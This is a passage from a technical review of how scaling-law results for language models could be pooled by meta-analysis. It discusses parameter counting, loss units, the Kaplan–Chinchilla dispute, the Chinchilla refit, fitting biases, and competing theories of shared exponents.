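| Covariates | A description of the training setup | 40 |
| Dose | Definitions of the formula's variables | 36 |
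| Response | A description of the evaluation | 29 |
| Error of the curve | A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| A way to check the fit | Analysis code | 19 |
| Individual arms | Scores or saved models | 17 |

Nearly all the papers report a curve, but only a third report the individual arms used to fit it. The arms are also small. Only 13 of the 51 papers report training a model with more than 2 billion parameters, and most used only models with fewer than 1 billion. Training a 2-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10^25, roughly 80,000 times as much. The developers of many frontier models don't disclose their training compute.

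### Counting parameters and compute

Two laboratories can report different sizes for the same language model because some researchers count the parameters in the embedding layer and others leave them out. This layer, the model's first, is a table that holds a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists seven studies that exclude embeddings from parameters or compute and three that include them.

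Whether a study counts embedding parameters in model size matters mostly for small models. Pearce and Song estimated from the models in Hoffmann and colleagues' study that a model with N other parameters has about 47,491 × N^(1/3) embedding parameters. By this estimate, embeddings double the size of a model with 10 million other parameters, but add 5% at 1 billion and 0.3% at 70 billion.

Even Hoffmann and colleagues' own parameter counts are ambiguous. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used a standard formula to recalculate the size of each of the 50 listed models from its published dimensions. The results differed from the reported sizes for every model, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%, but refitting the scaling law with the recalculated sizes hardly changed it. If every count were 15% too high, the fitted coefficient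 A would rise by about 5% and the exponent α would stay the same.

Miscounting every model by the same number of parameters does more damage, because it distorts the counts of small models proportionally more than those of large ones. When Schaeffer and colleagues shifted every model's count by up to 40 million parameters in either direction, with the smallest model at 42 million, the fitted α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Leaving out embeddings is an error of roughly this kind. A meta-analyst who pooled published exponents without recounting parameters could therefore find a large τ between model families that differ only in how their makers count.

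Differences in how studies calculate compute seem to be less of a problem for pooling. Li and colleagues compared the approximation 6 × N × D with a fuller count of operations and found no visible effect on the fitted laws. They warn that the approximation may fail for models that read very long inputs.

### Losses on different text

Loss is usually an average per token, and laboratories split text into tokens differently. A program that makes longer tokens gives the model fewer but harder predictions. Researchers can correct for this by converting the loss to bits per byte:

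bits per byte = loss per token / (0.693 × average bytes per token)

Some published scaling curves use ordinary loss, measured in nats per token, and others use bits per byte. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* reproduces curves from three well-known studies. The Chinchilla and Llama 3 curves are in ordinary loss, and the DeepSeek curve is in bits per byte. Dividing a loss by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) and by the average number of bytes per token converts it to bits per byte. The refitted formula's loss of 1.974 for Chinchilla would be 0.71 bits per byte if tokens averaged four bytes, and 0.63 if they averaged four and a half.

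The conversion divides E, A and B by the same number and leaves α and β unchanged. Measuring the training data in bytes instead of tokens changes only B. So if each laboratory uses one tokenizer throughout its study, differences between tokenizers hinder sharing whole curves (level 3) but not sharing exponents (level 2).

Bits per byte cannot correct for differences in the text itself. Repetitive computer code is easier to predict than a novel. Laboratories also tend to test a model on text held out from its own training data, so each model family is tested on different text, similar to what it was trained on. A meta-analyst with access to the saved models could run them all on the same text to make the responses comparable, although a family trained on similar text would still have an advantage.

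### Checkpoints, standard errors and clean curves

Training a separate model for every combination of size and data would often cost too much, so researchers can instead get many data points from one training run by saving and testing the model at intermediate stages, called checkpoints. But checkpoints from one run share their random start and their training data, so their errors are correlated, much like those of arms that share a placebo group. If ten checkpoints had errors with a correlation of 0.9, their average would be about as informative as 1.1 independent runs, and an analyst who counted them as ten arms would be far too confident in the result.

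Losses measured at checkpoints can also be biased. Training programs usually lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss. A model saved halfway through was trained without that decrease, so its loss is higher than if training had been planned to end there. Li and colleagues found that including checkpoints sometimes made their fits more stable, but not reliably.

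With a single run at each size, a paper can at best give standard errors for the fitted parameters, often by bootstrapping (refitting the curve to many random resamples of the data). But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the best-fitting parameters, even for Chinchilla's data, were sensitive to the range of data included in the fit, and that bootstrap intervals did not reflect this. Li and colleagues found that the predicted optimum for large budgets was below 18 tokens per parameter when they fitted only models with at most 18, and above 22 when they fitted only models with at least 22.

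Researchers also drop some data before fitting. Li and colleagues cite papers that excluded the smallest models, early checkpoints, or runs with too many parameters for their data. These exclusions may be sensible, but a meta-analyst needs to know about them.

It is hard to know how many untidy loss curves go unpublished. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a predictable loss curve is a sign of well-chosen training settings. A laboratory with a messy curve therefore has a good reason to change its settings and try again. This is sound engineering, but published curves may therefore come mostly from successful recipes, and their spread may understate how much a new model family could differ. Scaling research has no equivalent of medicine's registries of planned trials, which help analysts look for missing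 results.

### The Kaplan and Chinchilla dispute

The best-known conflict between scaling studies is over how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. If the best model size grows as C^a, where C is compute, then the best amount of data grows as C^(1−a). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., OpenAI, 2020) estimated a = 0.73. By this estimate, a laboratory with 100 times the compute should make its model 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much data. This advice influenced the design of GPT-3 and several later models.

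In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated that the optimal model size grows as compute raised to the power of about 0.5, so with a hundred times more compute, model size and training data should each grow about tenfold. They trained Chinchilla accordingly, and it outperformed larger models that had used similar amounts of compute.

Averaging the two exponents would have given 0.615 and led to a recommendation of a model 17 times larger, which neither study supported. Meta-regression would not have helped either, because the studies differed in their text, tokenizers, range of model sizes, training schedules and parameter counts, and two studies are too few to separate the effects of so many covariates. Researchers settled the dispute by changing these features one at a time.

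Pearce and Song began with algebra. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the best allocation has

a = β / (α + β)

and the refitted exponents give 0.3658 / (0.3478 + 0.3658) = 0.51. Kaplan and colleagues, however, left out embeddings and studied models as small as 768 parameters. In very small models, nearly all the parameters are embeddings, and their number grows only as the cube root of the rest. When a researcher counts only the rest, the size penalty therefore falls with an exponent of α/3 instead of α. Putting α/3 into the formula gives a = 0.76.

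Pearce and Song simulated models across the full range of sizes that Kaplan and colleagues used. They obtained a = 0.78 with the refitted Chinchilla parameters and 0.74 with the original ones. As a check, they trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. These runs gave a = 0.49 when embedding parameters were counted and 0.74 when they were excluded.

Pearce and Song also examined a disagreement about how fast the loss falls with compute. Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.057, while the refitted Chinchilla formula implies 0.178. But Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve that falls towards zero, whereas the Chinchilla exponent describes only the loss above E. When Pearce and Song simulated data from the Chinchilla formula and analysed it using Kaplan and colleagues' method, they got 0.069. Most of the gap therefore came from the method of analysis, and averaging the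 two published exponents would have been meaningless.

To investigate the dispute, Porian and colleagues trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two web text datasets and analysed more than 900 runs. They began with a setup close to Kaplan and colleagues' and corrected it step by step. The table shows the estimates of a with 95% confidence intervals.

| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
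|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues | 0.864 (0.82–0.90) | 0.835 (0.82–0.85) |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.699 (0.66–0.72) | 0.706 (0.69–0.72) |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.603 (0.57–0.63) | 0.602 (0.59–0.62) |
| Also match learning-rate decay to run length | 0.574 (0.54–0.61) | 0.571 (0.56–0.59) |
| Tune the optimizer instead, without decay | 0.518 (0.49–0.54) | 0.497 (0.49–0.50) |

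The output layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates compute by about 10% for the largest models and 90% for the smallest. Warmup is the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup for all models, about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the best training run for some small models. These models needed extra data to finish warmup, so small models appeared to need more data than they did. Tuning the optimizer involved choosing the learning rate, the batch size (the amount of text processed between adjustments) and one other setting separately for each model size.

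The corrections closed nearly all of the gap, and at Chinchilla's compute the final law predicted a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's. The two papers agree that counting was the largest single cause but disagree on how much it explains. Porian and colleagues point out that Kaplan and colleagues' estimate was 0.88 before an adjustment for batch size and 0.73 after it. Pearce and Song explain the 0.73 estimate, mainly by counting, but explaining 0.88 also requires the warmup and the optimizer settings.

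Covariates could explain this apparent disagreement about language models, because it came from identifiable features of the studies. But measuring the effects of those features took new training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the learning-rate schedule caused the difference, but it turned out to matter little. A meta-analyst should therefore treat authors' explanations of why their results differ from others' as hypotheses.

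DeepSeek attributes its varying exponents to text quality, an explanation that deserves the same caution. Its highest exponent, 0.578, came from OpenWebText2, but Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset. They suspect that DeepSeek repeated some of the text in training, because the dataset is small for DeepSeek's compute budgets. If they are right, data quality is a weaker covariate than DeepSeek's results suggest.

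Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at small compute budgets, but made little difference at larger ones. A meta-regression that gave each study a constant shift would therefore fit badly. The regression would instead have to let the effect of poor tuning shrink as compute grows, or leave out small untuned models. Otherwise, badly trained small models would make the curve too steep and the forecast for a large model too optimistic.

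### Rebuilding Chinchilla's data from a figure

Besiroglu and colleagues could recover Chinchilla's individual runs because the original paper's PDF stored a graph of them as shapes with exact positions and colours. A point's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. The colour scale had only 256 shades, so each loss was precise only to about 0.01. They recovered 245 points but excluded five from their main fit because those models had very little data for their size and unusually high losses.

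The refit changed the practical advice as well as the parameters. The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's scale, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20, which their other two methods supported. The refitted formula implies about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported an interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a at 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, which makes their interval about 50 times wider. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would require around 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

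One of the original study's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over data points instead of summing them, which made the value it was minimizing very small. The program also stopped early in the bootstrap refits, so their estimates hardly moved from the starting values and looked extremely precise.

Such a mistake would badly distort a meta-analysis that weights studies by their precision, because an interval 50 times too narrow gives a study 2,500 times too much weight. A random-effects model limits the damage because τ caps the weight of any one study, but the study would still get too much weight.

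Rounding caused another problem. The paper printed β as 0.28, while a comment in its source file gave 0.2849. The formula predicts a loss of 1.937 for Chinchilla with all the rounded values and 1.921 with the unrounded ones. The difference of 0.016 is almost half the improvement from quadrupling the compute.

The refitted values also depend on which points are included and which fitting criterion is used. With the five excluded points restored, Besiroglu and colleagues obtained E = 1.89 and β = 0.452, which predict a loss of about 2.01 for Chinchilla instead of 1.974. Restoring this 2% of the data changes the prediction by more than quadrupling compute would. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* fitted 217 of the reconstructed points by several criteria and got β from 0.408 to 0.459 and E from 1.827 to 1.905.

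### Bias in a standard fitting method

Many laboratories, including DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft, have estimated a by a simpler method, Hoffmann and colleagues' Approach 2. Researchers train models of different sizes at each of several compute budgets. At a fixed budget, a very small model lacks capacity and a very large one gets too little data, so a graph of loss against the logarithm of size is U-shaped. The researchers fit a parabola to each U, take its lowest point as the best size for that budget, and then fit a line through the best sizes.

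*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* shows that Approach 2 can give wrong answers even when the data contain no noise. The fitted parabola's minimum matches that of the U-shaped loss curve when α and β are equal, because the curve is then symmetric. Otherwise one side is steeper and the parabola's minimum is slightly off. The predicted sizes are too large or too small by the same factor at every budget, so the exponent a is still correct.

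For text models this error is small. With exponents like those Hoffmann and colleagues published, the predicted amount of data for a budget of 10^24 FLOP was 0.3% too low when the tested sizes ranged from half to twice the optimum, and 5% too low when they ranged from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum. With exponents of 0.46 and 0.15, the wider range gave an error of 23%.

A bigger problem arises when the tested sizes are not centred on the optimum, which researchers don't know in advance. If the sizes are further off-centre at large budgets than at small ones, the estimate of a is wrong too, and the error grows with extrapolation. The published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek all show signs of this.

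For Llama 3, the paper recovered the data points from Meta's graph and compared the parabola method with a direct fit of the full formula. At the 405B model's budget, the parabola method's estimate of the optimal amount of data was about 60% higher than the direct fit's. If the direct fit is right, using the higher estimate would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million). Nobody has trained both versions to check. But the two methods nearly agreed once the researchers removed off-centre points and budgets with too little curvature, which suggests that the error was in the parabola method.

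Pooling more studies would not remove this bias. Averaging tends to cancel random errors, but errors from a shared method may all be in the same direction. A meta-analyst who has the individual runs can refit the full formula to all of them. Even in simulations where the parabola method had no bias, this direct fit had about one eighth of the variance.

### Raw runs or published parameters?

Published parameters are much easier to collect. *Scaling laws literature review* (Villalobos, 2023) tabulates published laws for many tasks and architectures. Such a table is a good index of the literature, but averaging its exponents is risky because those from different formulas or counting rules don't measure the same thing.

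The parameters of a single formula are also hard to average, because errors in one offset errors in another. In Besiroglu and colleagues' two fits, B is 12,530 with the five unusual points and 2,085 without them. Yet at 10 billion tokens, the irreducible loss plus the data penalty is 2.27 in one fit and 2.28 in the other, because the fit with the larger B also has a larger β. Averaging B, β and E separately gives 2.45 at the same point. Averaging the logarithm of B instead of B gives 2.27, so an analyst could avoid this error. But weighting the fits properly also requires the covariances between the parameters, which a table of standard errors does not include.

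Errors in published parameters also spread to later studies. Besiroglu and colleagues list several that reused the faulty Chinchilla values, including one on the cost of running models and another on carbon emissions. A meta-analyst who treated such studies as independent evidence would count the same error several times.

It is therefore better to pool raw runs wherever they exist. The analyst can then count parameters by one rule, fit one formula by one criterion, and group checkpoints by run. Ding had the results of all 11,536 runs in the study of older machine-learning methods, so could both pool the fitted exponents in a random-effects analysis and fit shared exponents directly to the data points. Few language-model studies allow this comparison. However, Porian and colleagues and Li and colleagues have released their runs, the Chinchilla reconstruction is public, and Choshen and colleagues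 have assembled results for 485 models.

Refitting raw runs can't repair a model trained with a bad warmup, and the laboratories that share their data may not be typical. Requiring raw runs would also exclude about two thirds of the papers in Li and colleagues' survey. For some of these papers, an analyst could recover the data points from graphs. For the rest, the analyst could use the published formula to calculate losses within the range of models the study trained, and give those values wide error margins. These losses should be more trustworthy than the formula's parameters, because the parameters' errors largely cancel within that range.

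## Do different language models share one curve from scale to loss?

The broadest test of the shared-curve assumption on loss uses a dataset of 485 models that Choshen and colleagues assembled. The dataset covers 1.9 million training steps and includes families such as GPT-3, OPT, Pythia, OLMo and Bloom. The researchers fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to different parts of it, all with the Chinchilla formula. For each family, they fitted the formula to the smaller models and compared its prediction for the largest model with that model's actual loss.

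### Borrowing part of a curve

All five fitted parameters differed between families, often widely. Taken at face value, this rules out both a common curve (level 3) and common exponents (level 2). But curves with different parameters can predict similar losses, and forecasters care about the predicted loss. The experiment in which Choshen and colleagues borrowed A and α is therefore a better test.

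The borrowed values came from a 2024 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, and the rest came from a single model size in the new family. At a single size, the size penalty A/N^α is constant, so the loss curve during training gives B and β but only the sum of E and the size penalty. The borrowed values then determine how much that sum will fall in a larger model.

This worked very well for OLMo, a family of open models. Checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter model with an error below 1%. The refitted Chinchilla formula implies that such an increase in size should lower the loss by about 0.18, or roughly 8%, so the borrowed values predicted most of the improvement.

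Borrowing worked badly for OPT, Meta's family of open models. Predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37% when they started from the 8.7-billion-parameter model, 25% from the 13-billion-parameter model and 15% from the 30-billion-parameter model. Borrowing also failed for T5-Pile, an encoder-decoder model, which uses one network to process the input text and another to generate the output.

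For comparison, Choshen and colleagues calculated the error from assuming that the largest model in a family will be no better than the best smaller one. This error averaged 18% across families, and two of the three OPT forecasts had larger errors than that. A law fitted to OPT's four smallest models predicted its largest with an error below 10%, so OPT is not inherently unpredictable.

However, the borrowed size penalty may not have caused the OPT failure. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, growing from 8.7 to 175 billion parameters lowers the loss by only 0.11, or about 5%, so an error of 37% must come mostly from something else, perhaps a poorly estimated data penalty. Including the beginning of training in the fit may have contributed, since dropping the first 10 billion tokens from ordinary fits to OPT and Pythia reduced errors from above 15% to between 4% and 10%.

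Choshen and colleagues consider an error of about 4% the best a scaling law can usually achieve. Retraining alone can cause almost as much variation, and they found no design change that was widely adopted because of a smaller difference. In one experiment they cite, doubling the training data lowered the loss by about 4%, and in another, switching to a different kind of text changed it by about 10%. By this standard, the OLMo forecast was about as accurate as could be expected.

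The same standard is much too lax for a frontier model. Chinchilla's loss of 1.974 is only 0.157 above the irreducible loss, and a 4% error is 0.079, half of that gap. Closing half the gap would take about 50 times the compute, so a pooled curve can be as accurate as Choshen and colleagues think possible and still misjudge a large model by the equivalent of that increase.

### Different parameters, almost the same curve

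Suppose two laboratories fit the same models and publish different parameters. The first reports E = 1.80, A = 480 and α = 0.35, and the second reports E = 1.74, A = 204 and α = 0.30. For simplicity, assume unlimited training data, so that the loss is E + A/N^α.

| Parameters | Loss with α = 0.35 | Loss with α = 0.30 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.561 | 2.552 | −0.009 |
| 1 billion | 2.140 | 2.147 | +0.007 |
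| 10 billion | 1.952 | 1.944 | −0.008 |
| 100 billion | 1.868 | 1.842 | −0.026 |
| 1 trillion | 1.830 | 1.791 | −0.039 |

If both laboratories trained models with 100 million to 10 billion parameters, they could not distinguish these curves from their data, because the curves differ by less than 0.01 in that range, well within the variation that retraining can cause. The smaller exponent makes the size penalty shrink more slowly, but the lower E means that the penalty makes up more of the loss, and the two effects nearly cancel. They no longer cancel far above the tested sizes. At a trillion parameters the curves differ by 0.039, which is more than Chinchilla's loss would fall if its compute were quadrupled.

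*Skaling* (2026) describes this problem as "wide valleys" of different parameter values that fit almost equally well, and singles out E as hard to estimate because the other parameters can easily compensate for it. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) says E is hard to estimate because only large models trained for a long time on a lot of data reach a loss close to E, and these are the most expensive to produce.

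The size and data penalties can also compensate for each other. If a laboratory gives every model 20 tokens per parameter, N and D rise together, and the fit can't separate their effects on the loss. According to *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), such fits become even less stable when the models are close in size or when the two exponents are nearly equal. Most studies of language models find nearly equal exponents.

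Choshen and colleagues found that, across model families, the logarithm of A rises almost linearly with α, and the logarithm of B does the same with β. The main exceptions are T5-Pile and four families trained on repeated text. Three combinations of the five parameters account for 99.49% of the variation between families, so Choshen and colleagues suggest that scaling laws may need fewer than five free parameters.

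If P is a family's size penalty at some typical size N₀, then A = P × N₀^α, so log A = log P + α log N₀. Families with similar penalties at that size will therefore lie close to a straight line when log A is plotted against α, whatever their exponents are. But estimation error also produces a line, because a fit that overestimates α will also overestimate A. The pattern therefore suggests that many families have similar penalties at the sizes studied, but it doesn't show whether their exponents really differ.

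A meta-analyst who pools only the published exponents would mistake the gap between 0.35 and 0.30 in the example for a real difference between laboratories, and would overestimate τ. Pooling losses from within the tested range avoids this. Losses at three model sizes, such as 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, are enough to recover E, A and α. The pooled curve would still be uncertain at a trillion parameters, but theory could reduce that uncertainty if it fixed the exponents in advance.

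### The argument for fixed exponents

Liu and Gore propose shared exponents of 1/3 for model size, 1/3 for data and 1/6 for compute, and trace them to three mechanisms.

- **Training time.** A language model's last operation, softmax, turns scores into probabilities for the next token. As the model grows confident, softmax responds less to further changes in the scores, and learning slows down. In their analysis, this part of the loss falls as 1/t^(1/3), where t is training time adjusted for the learning rate. A model in large-scale training rarely sees the same text twice, so t is roughly proportional to D, and the data exponent is also 1/3.
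- **Width.** A model's width is the number of values it uses to represent a token. Models store more features than they have room for, so the features overlap and interfere. The resulting error is proportional to 1/width.
- **Depth.** Most layers make similar small corrections, and their errors partly average out. This leaves an error proportional to 1/depth.

A model has about 12 × width² × depth parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, the parameter count N grows as the cube of the width, so errors proportional to 1/width and 1/depth both shrink as 1/N^(1/3). If the tokens also grow in proportion to N, then N grows as the square root of compute, so the errors shrink with compute with the exponent of 1/6. Ten times the compute would then remove 32% of the loss above E in any model family.

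Liu and Gore tested this on the public Pythia suite, the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, and Farseer, a family of models from a 2025 scaling study. They mostly fixed the exponents at their theoretical values, but also reported results from estimating them from the data.

| Models | Data used | Freely fitted exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Four models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters | Training time 0.31 to 0.37 |
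| Chinchilla | 235 of 245 runs | Data 0.34 ± 0.01, width 0.87 ± 0.06, depth 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer | 324 of 404 runs | Data 0.349 ± 0.009, size 0.30 ± 0.01 |

Three separately designed model families all give data exponents close to 1/3, which is impressive. The evidence on size is weaker, because Farseer's size exponent is more than three standard errors below 1/3 and Chinchilla's width exponent is about two standard errors below 1. Liu and Gore call these values "broadly consistent" with the theory, which is reasonable if the theory is used as a physical explanation but less so if it is used to forecast far outside the data.

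Before fitting, they also excluded the ten Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest losses. There is a case for excluding poorly trained models, because the theory applies only to well-trained ones. However, they chose how many runs to exclude by minimizing the standard errors, which favours subsets that fit the formula closely.

The test on compute is less informative. A curve with its exponent fixed at 1/6 explains 99.95% of the variation in the best losses at seven Chinchilla compute levels, but a curve with a somewhat different exponent and a different E might fit almost as well, as the example of the two invented laboratories shows.

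The coefficients vary more. For a model with Chinchilla's parameters and tokens, the fitted coefficients imply a total penalty of 0.16 for Farseer, 0.19 for Chinchilla and 0.33 for Pythia. Some of this spread comes from measurement. Liu and Gore tested Pythia on text from a different source than its training data, and its data coefficient is uncertain by about 20%. They consider the variation modest given such uncertainties, but using Farseer's coefficients for a family like Pythia would underestimate the penalty by about half.

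The coefficients are hard to estimate even when the exponents are fixed. Fitting the Chinchilla runs with separate terms for width and depth gives an optimum of 36 tokens per parameter, while using a single term for the number of parameters gives 24. The optimum depends on the cube of the ratio between the two coefficients, so small errors in them change it substantially.

### The argument that exponents depend on the data

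Most theories of scaling attribute the exponents to the training data. Text contains some very common patterns and many rare ones. If a model learns the common patterns first, its progress slows at a rate that depends on how quickly the remaining patterns become rarer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), for example, derives the Chinchilla formula from a theory in which the mixture of tasks in the training data sets the exponents.

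Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into numerical predictions in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Their theory uses two properties of a body of text. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as 1/n^c. The uncertainty about the next token falls with the number n of preceding tokens known, roughly as 1/n^g.

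A model that trains on D tokens can only learn correlations that exceed sampling noise, which is about 1/√D. Correlations that shrink with distance n as 1/n^c fall to that level at n = D^(1/(2c)), the longest useful distance. If the model quickly learns everything within that distance, its remaining excess loss is proportional to 1/n^g, or 1/D^(g/(2c)), so the data exponent is g/(2c).

| Text | g | c | Predicted data exponent |
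|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained small GPT-2-style and Llama-style models on both texts, and the measured learning curves were compatible with these predictions. Different architectures also gave consistent values of g. They suggest that a broad class of deep networks may share exponents on the same data but differ in their coefficients. They agree with Liu and Gore on this, so the dispute is mainly about whether changing the text changes the exponent.

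The experiment is weak evidence on that question. The two predictions differ by 0.044, with a standard error of about 0.028, so they don't clearly show that the two texts have different exponents. It is more puzzling that both are only about half of 1/3.

Some of this gap may come from the formula. In their main test, Cagnetta and colleagues rescale the raw losses without subtracting an irreducible loss, E. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found that leaving E out of a fit to six Pythia models nearly halved the size exponent. The tests were also small, with models that could use only a few tens of preceding tokens, while current models read inputs thousands of times longer.

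*On the origin of neural scaling laws* also reports experiments that varied the complexity of the training text. The researchers trained two-layer models on artificial text in which each token depends only on the one before it, then on text generated by small language models, and finally on ordinary web text.

| Training text | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Each token depends only on the previous one | 0.98 | 0.55 |
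| Generated by a one-layer model | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Generated by a two-layer model | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | about 0.50 | about 0.5 |

The size exponent falls by half as the text becomes more complex, mostly between the first two rows, while the data exponent hardly changes. This counts against the idea that size exponents are the same on any text. But Liu and Gore claim this only for text whose next token is fairly predictable, and even the simplest text here is much less predictable than real language. Different kinds of real text might still have similar exponents.

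The same paper provides some support for Liu and Gore. Its models also followed scaling laws on random walks through a random network, where the data contain no power laws, so the loss can follow a power law even when the data do not. But the exponents on one such network were about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data, far from 1/3.

The training recipe may matter as much as the text. On web text, two-layer models had a size exponent of 0.35 with a standard setup, but about 0.50 with maximal update parameterization, a method that adjusts the initial parameters and learning rates to a model's width. The experiments also differed in context length and batch size, so the cause is uncertain. Still, a laboratory that changes its recipe between model generations could get a different exponent on the same text.

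Even one model family may not have a single exponent. Fitting the Chinchilla data separately for each model size gave data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. The average squared error was about one sixth of the usual formula's. However, separate fits have many more free parameters, so they would fit better in any case, and some of the range must be noise.

Liu and Gore suggest that both camps may be right about different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are vague and the exponent depends on the data. Later, once the model is confident, the softmax mechanism determines the exponent, which approaches 1/3. They report that the values Cagnetta and colleagues predicted agree with the early stage. If this explanation is correct, a forecaster who fits only small, short runs will underestimate the exponent and predict too little progress. Training several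 models on very different texts well into the later stage would test the explanation, because their exponents should converge.

### Carrying a law over to new text

*Meta-Scaling Laws* examines when a scaling law fitted on one body of text will hold on another. It treats the new text as a transformed version of the old one and distinguishes reversible transformations from irreversible ones. If the transformation is reversible, the paper argues that the exponents and E stay the same and only the coefficients can change. Anyone with a good predictor for the original text could undo the transformation, apply the predictor and get the same loss.

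This argument applies only to transformations that are easy enough to undo. Encryption is reversible, but a model trained on well-encrypted text without the key would learn almost nothing. The experiments used much milder changes, such as passing the model's internal representations of tokens through a fixed random network, which left the curves nearly unchanged.

If the transformation destroys information, the law becomes

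L = E + A/N^α + (B/D^β) × ρ^(−ν) + κ(1 − ρ)^μ

where ρ is the share of the useful information that survives, and ν, κ and μ are constants fitted on the original text. With ρ = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. A lower ρ increases the data penalty and adds a loss that no amount of data can remove.

The most relevant test for pooling went from web text to hospital discharge summaries. Estimating ρ from how well the file-compression program gzip compressed each text gave 0.54.

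| | Fitted on web text | Predicted for hospital text | Fitted on hospital text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exponent β | 0.33 | 0.321 | 0.325 |
| Irreducible loss E | 2.80 | 4.00 | 4.41 |

The predicted exponent is within 1.3% of the fitted one, but reusing the web-text exponent without any theory would have been about as accurate. The result is therefore better evidence that the two texts share an exponent than that the theory can predict changes in one. The theory did improve the prediction of E, reducing the error from 1.61 to 0.41. That error is still large for a forecast, at about twelve times the reduction in loss expected from quadrupling Chinchilla's compute. The predicted E also depends on how ρ is estimated, and a cruder estimate based on vocabulary size gave 3.56.

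The paper's claim to recover data exponents within 3% doesn't hold in all of its tests. The errors were between 3% and 6% when the researchers added noise to hospital measurements, and 10% and 14% on images. For a fixed ρ, the formula changes the coefficient B but not β, yet the fitted β for the hospital measurements fell from 0.32 to 0.19 under heavy noise. The researchers acknowledge that such an "effective exponent" depends on how the analyst fits the curve.

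*LLMs on the Line* (2025) fits curves that relate a model's loss on one text directly to its loss on another. Each analysis uses 200 to 800 checkpoints, and the paper concludes that the training data determine these curves. A meta-analyst could use such curves to convert losses on different test texts to a common scale before pooling them, but would probably need a separate conversion for each kind of training data.

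These curves could also help settle the dispute over exponents. If the loss above E on one text is proportional to the k-th power of the loss above E on another, the first text's scaling exponents are k times the second's. The exponents can therefore be universal only if k is 1 for every pair of texts.

### Pooling whole curves

All of these analyses depend on a formula, but Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025) pooled curves without one in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*. They trained 30 small GPT-style models, with five widths and six depths, and recorded how each model's loss fell during training. Their statistical model, a hierarchical Gaussian process, treats each learning curve as a random variation on a shared average curve and estimates how closely groups of curves resemble each other. This is close to level 4, except that whole curves vary rather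 than the parameters of a formula.

They hid the curves of some models, predicted them from the rest, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the best loss against the logarithm of compute. With all 30 curves, the slope was −0.056.

| Share of the full compute used | Predicted slope | Spread over ten repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | −0.043 | 0.002 |
| 34% | −0.052 | 0.005 |
| 85% | −0.059 | 0.006 |

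With a third of the compute, the prediction was fairly close. The prediction made with the least compute missed by 0.013, even though repeated runs varied by only 0.002. It implies that the loss falls by 18% over a hundredfold increase in compute, while the line from the full data implies 23%. Pooling made the forecasts agree with each other before it made them accurate, which is a risk for any pooled analysis with few large models.

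Schram and colleagues call their hierarchies exchangeable, meaning only that grouping the models by depth first works about as well as grouping them by width first. Their models all had the same training text and code, so the results provide little evidence about how similar model families from different laboratories are. Their straight line also has no term for irreducible loss, so it is unsuitable for extrapolating much further.

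### How much sharing does the evidence support?

For loss, the best-supported assumption is level 4, in which exponents vary little between families but coefficients vary a lot. In the Chinchilla refit, the Farseer runs and the web-text fit from *Meta-Scaling Laws*, size exponents lie between 0.30 and 0.35 and data exponents between 0.33 and 0.37. All three fits include E. A common exponent of 1/3 is therefore a sensible starting point for a conventional transformer trained on ordinary text.

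The 1/3 figure is approximate. Three sets of runs are too few to estimate τ with confidence, and the two-layer models show that an unusual architecture or recipe can produce exponents near 0.5. If a laboratory has changed its methods, a forecaster should start with a wider distribution and update it using results from the new family's small models.

Level 3 has little support. The irreducible loss changes with the text and the tokenizer, and the coefficients differ even when every family has the same exponents, so a forecaster needs some losses from the new family before predicting its larger models. Published curves can reduce the number of runs needed, as they did for OLMo, but the failure with OPT is a good reason to test more than one size.

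## Do different language models share one curve from compute to benchmark scores?

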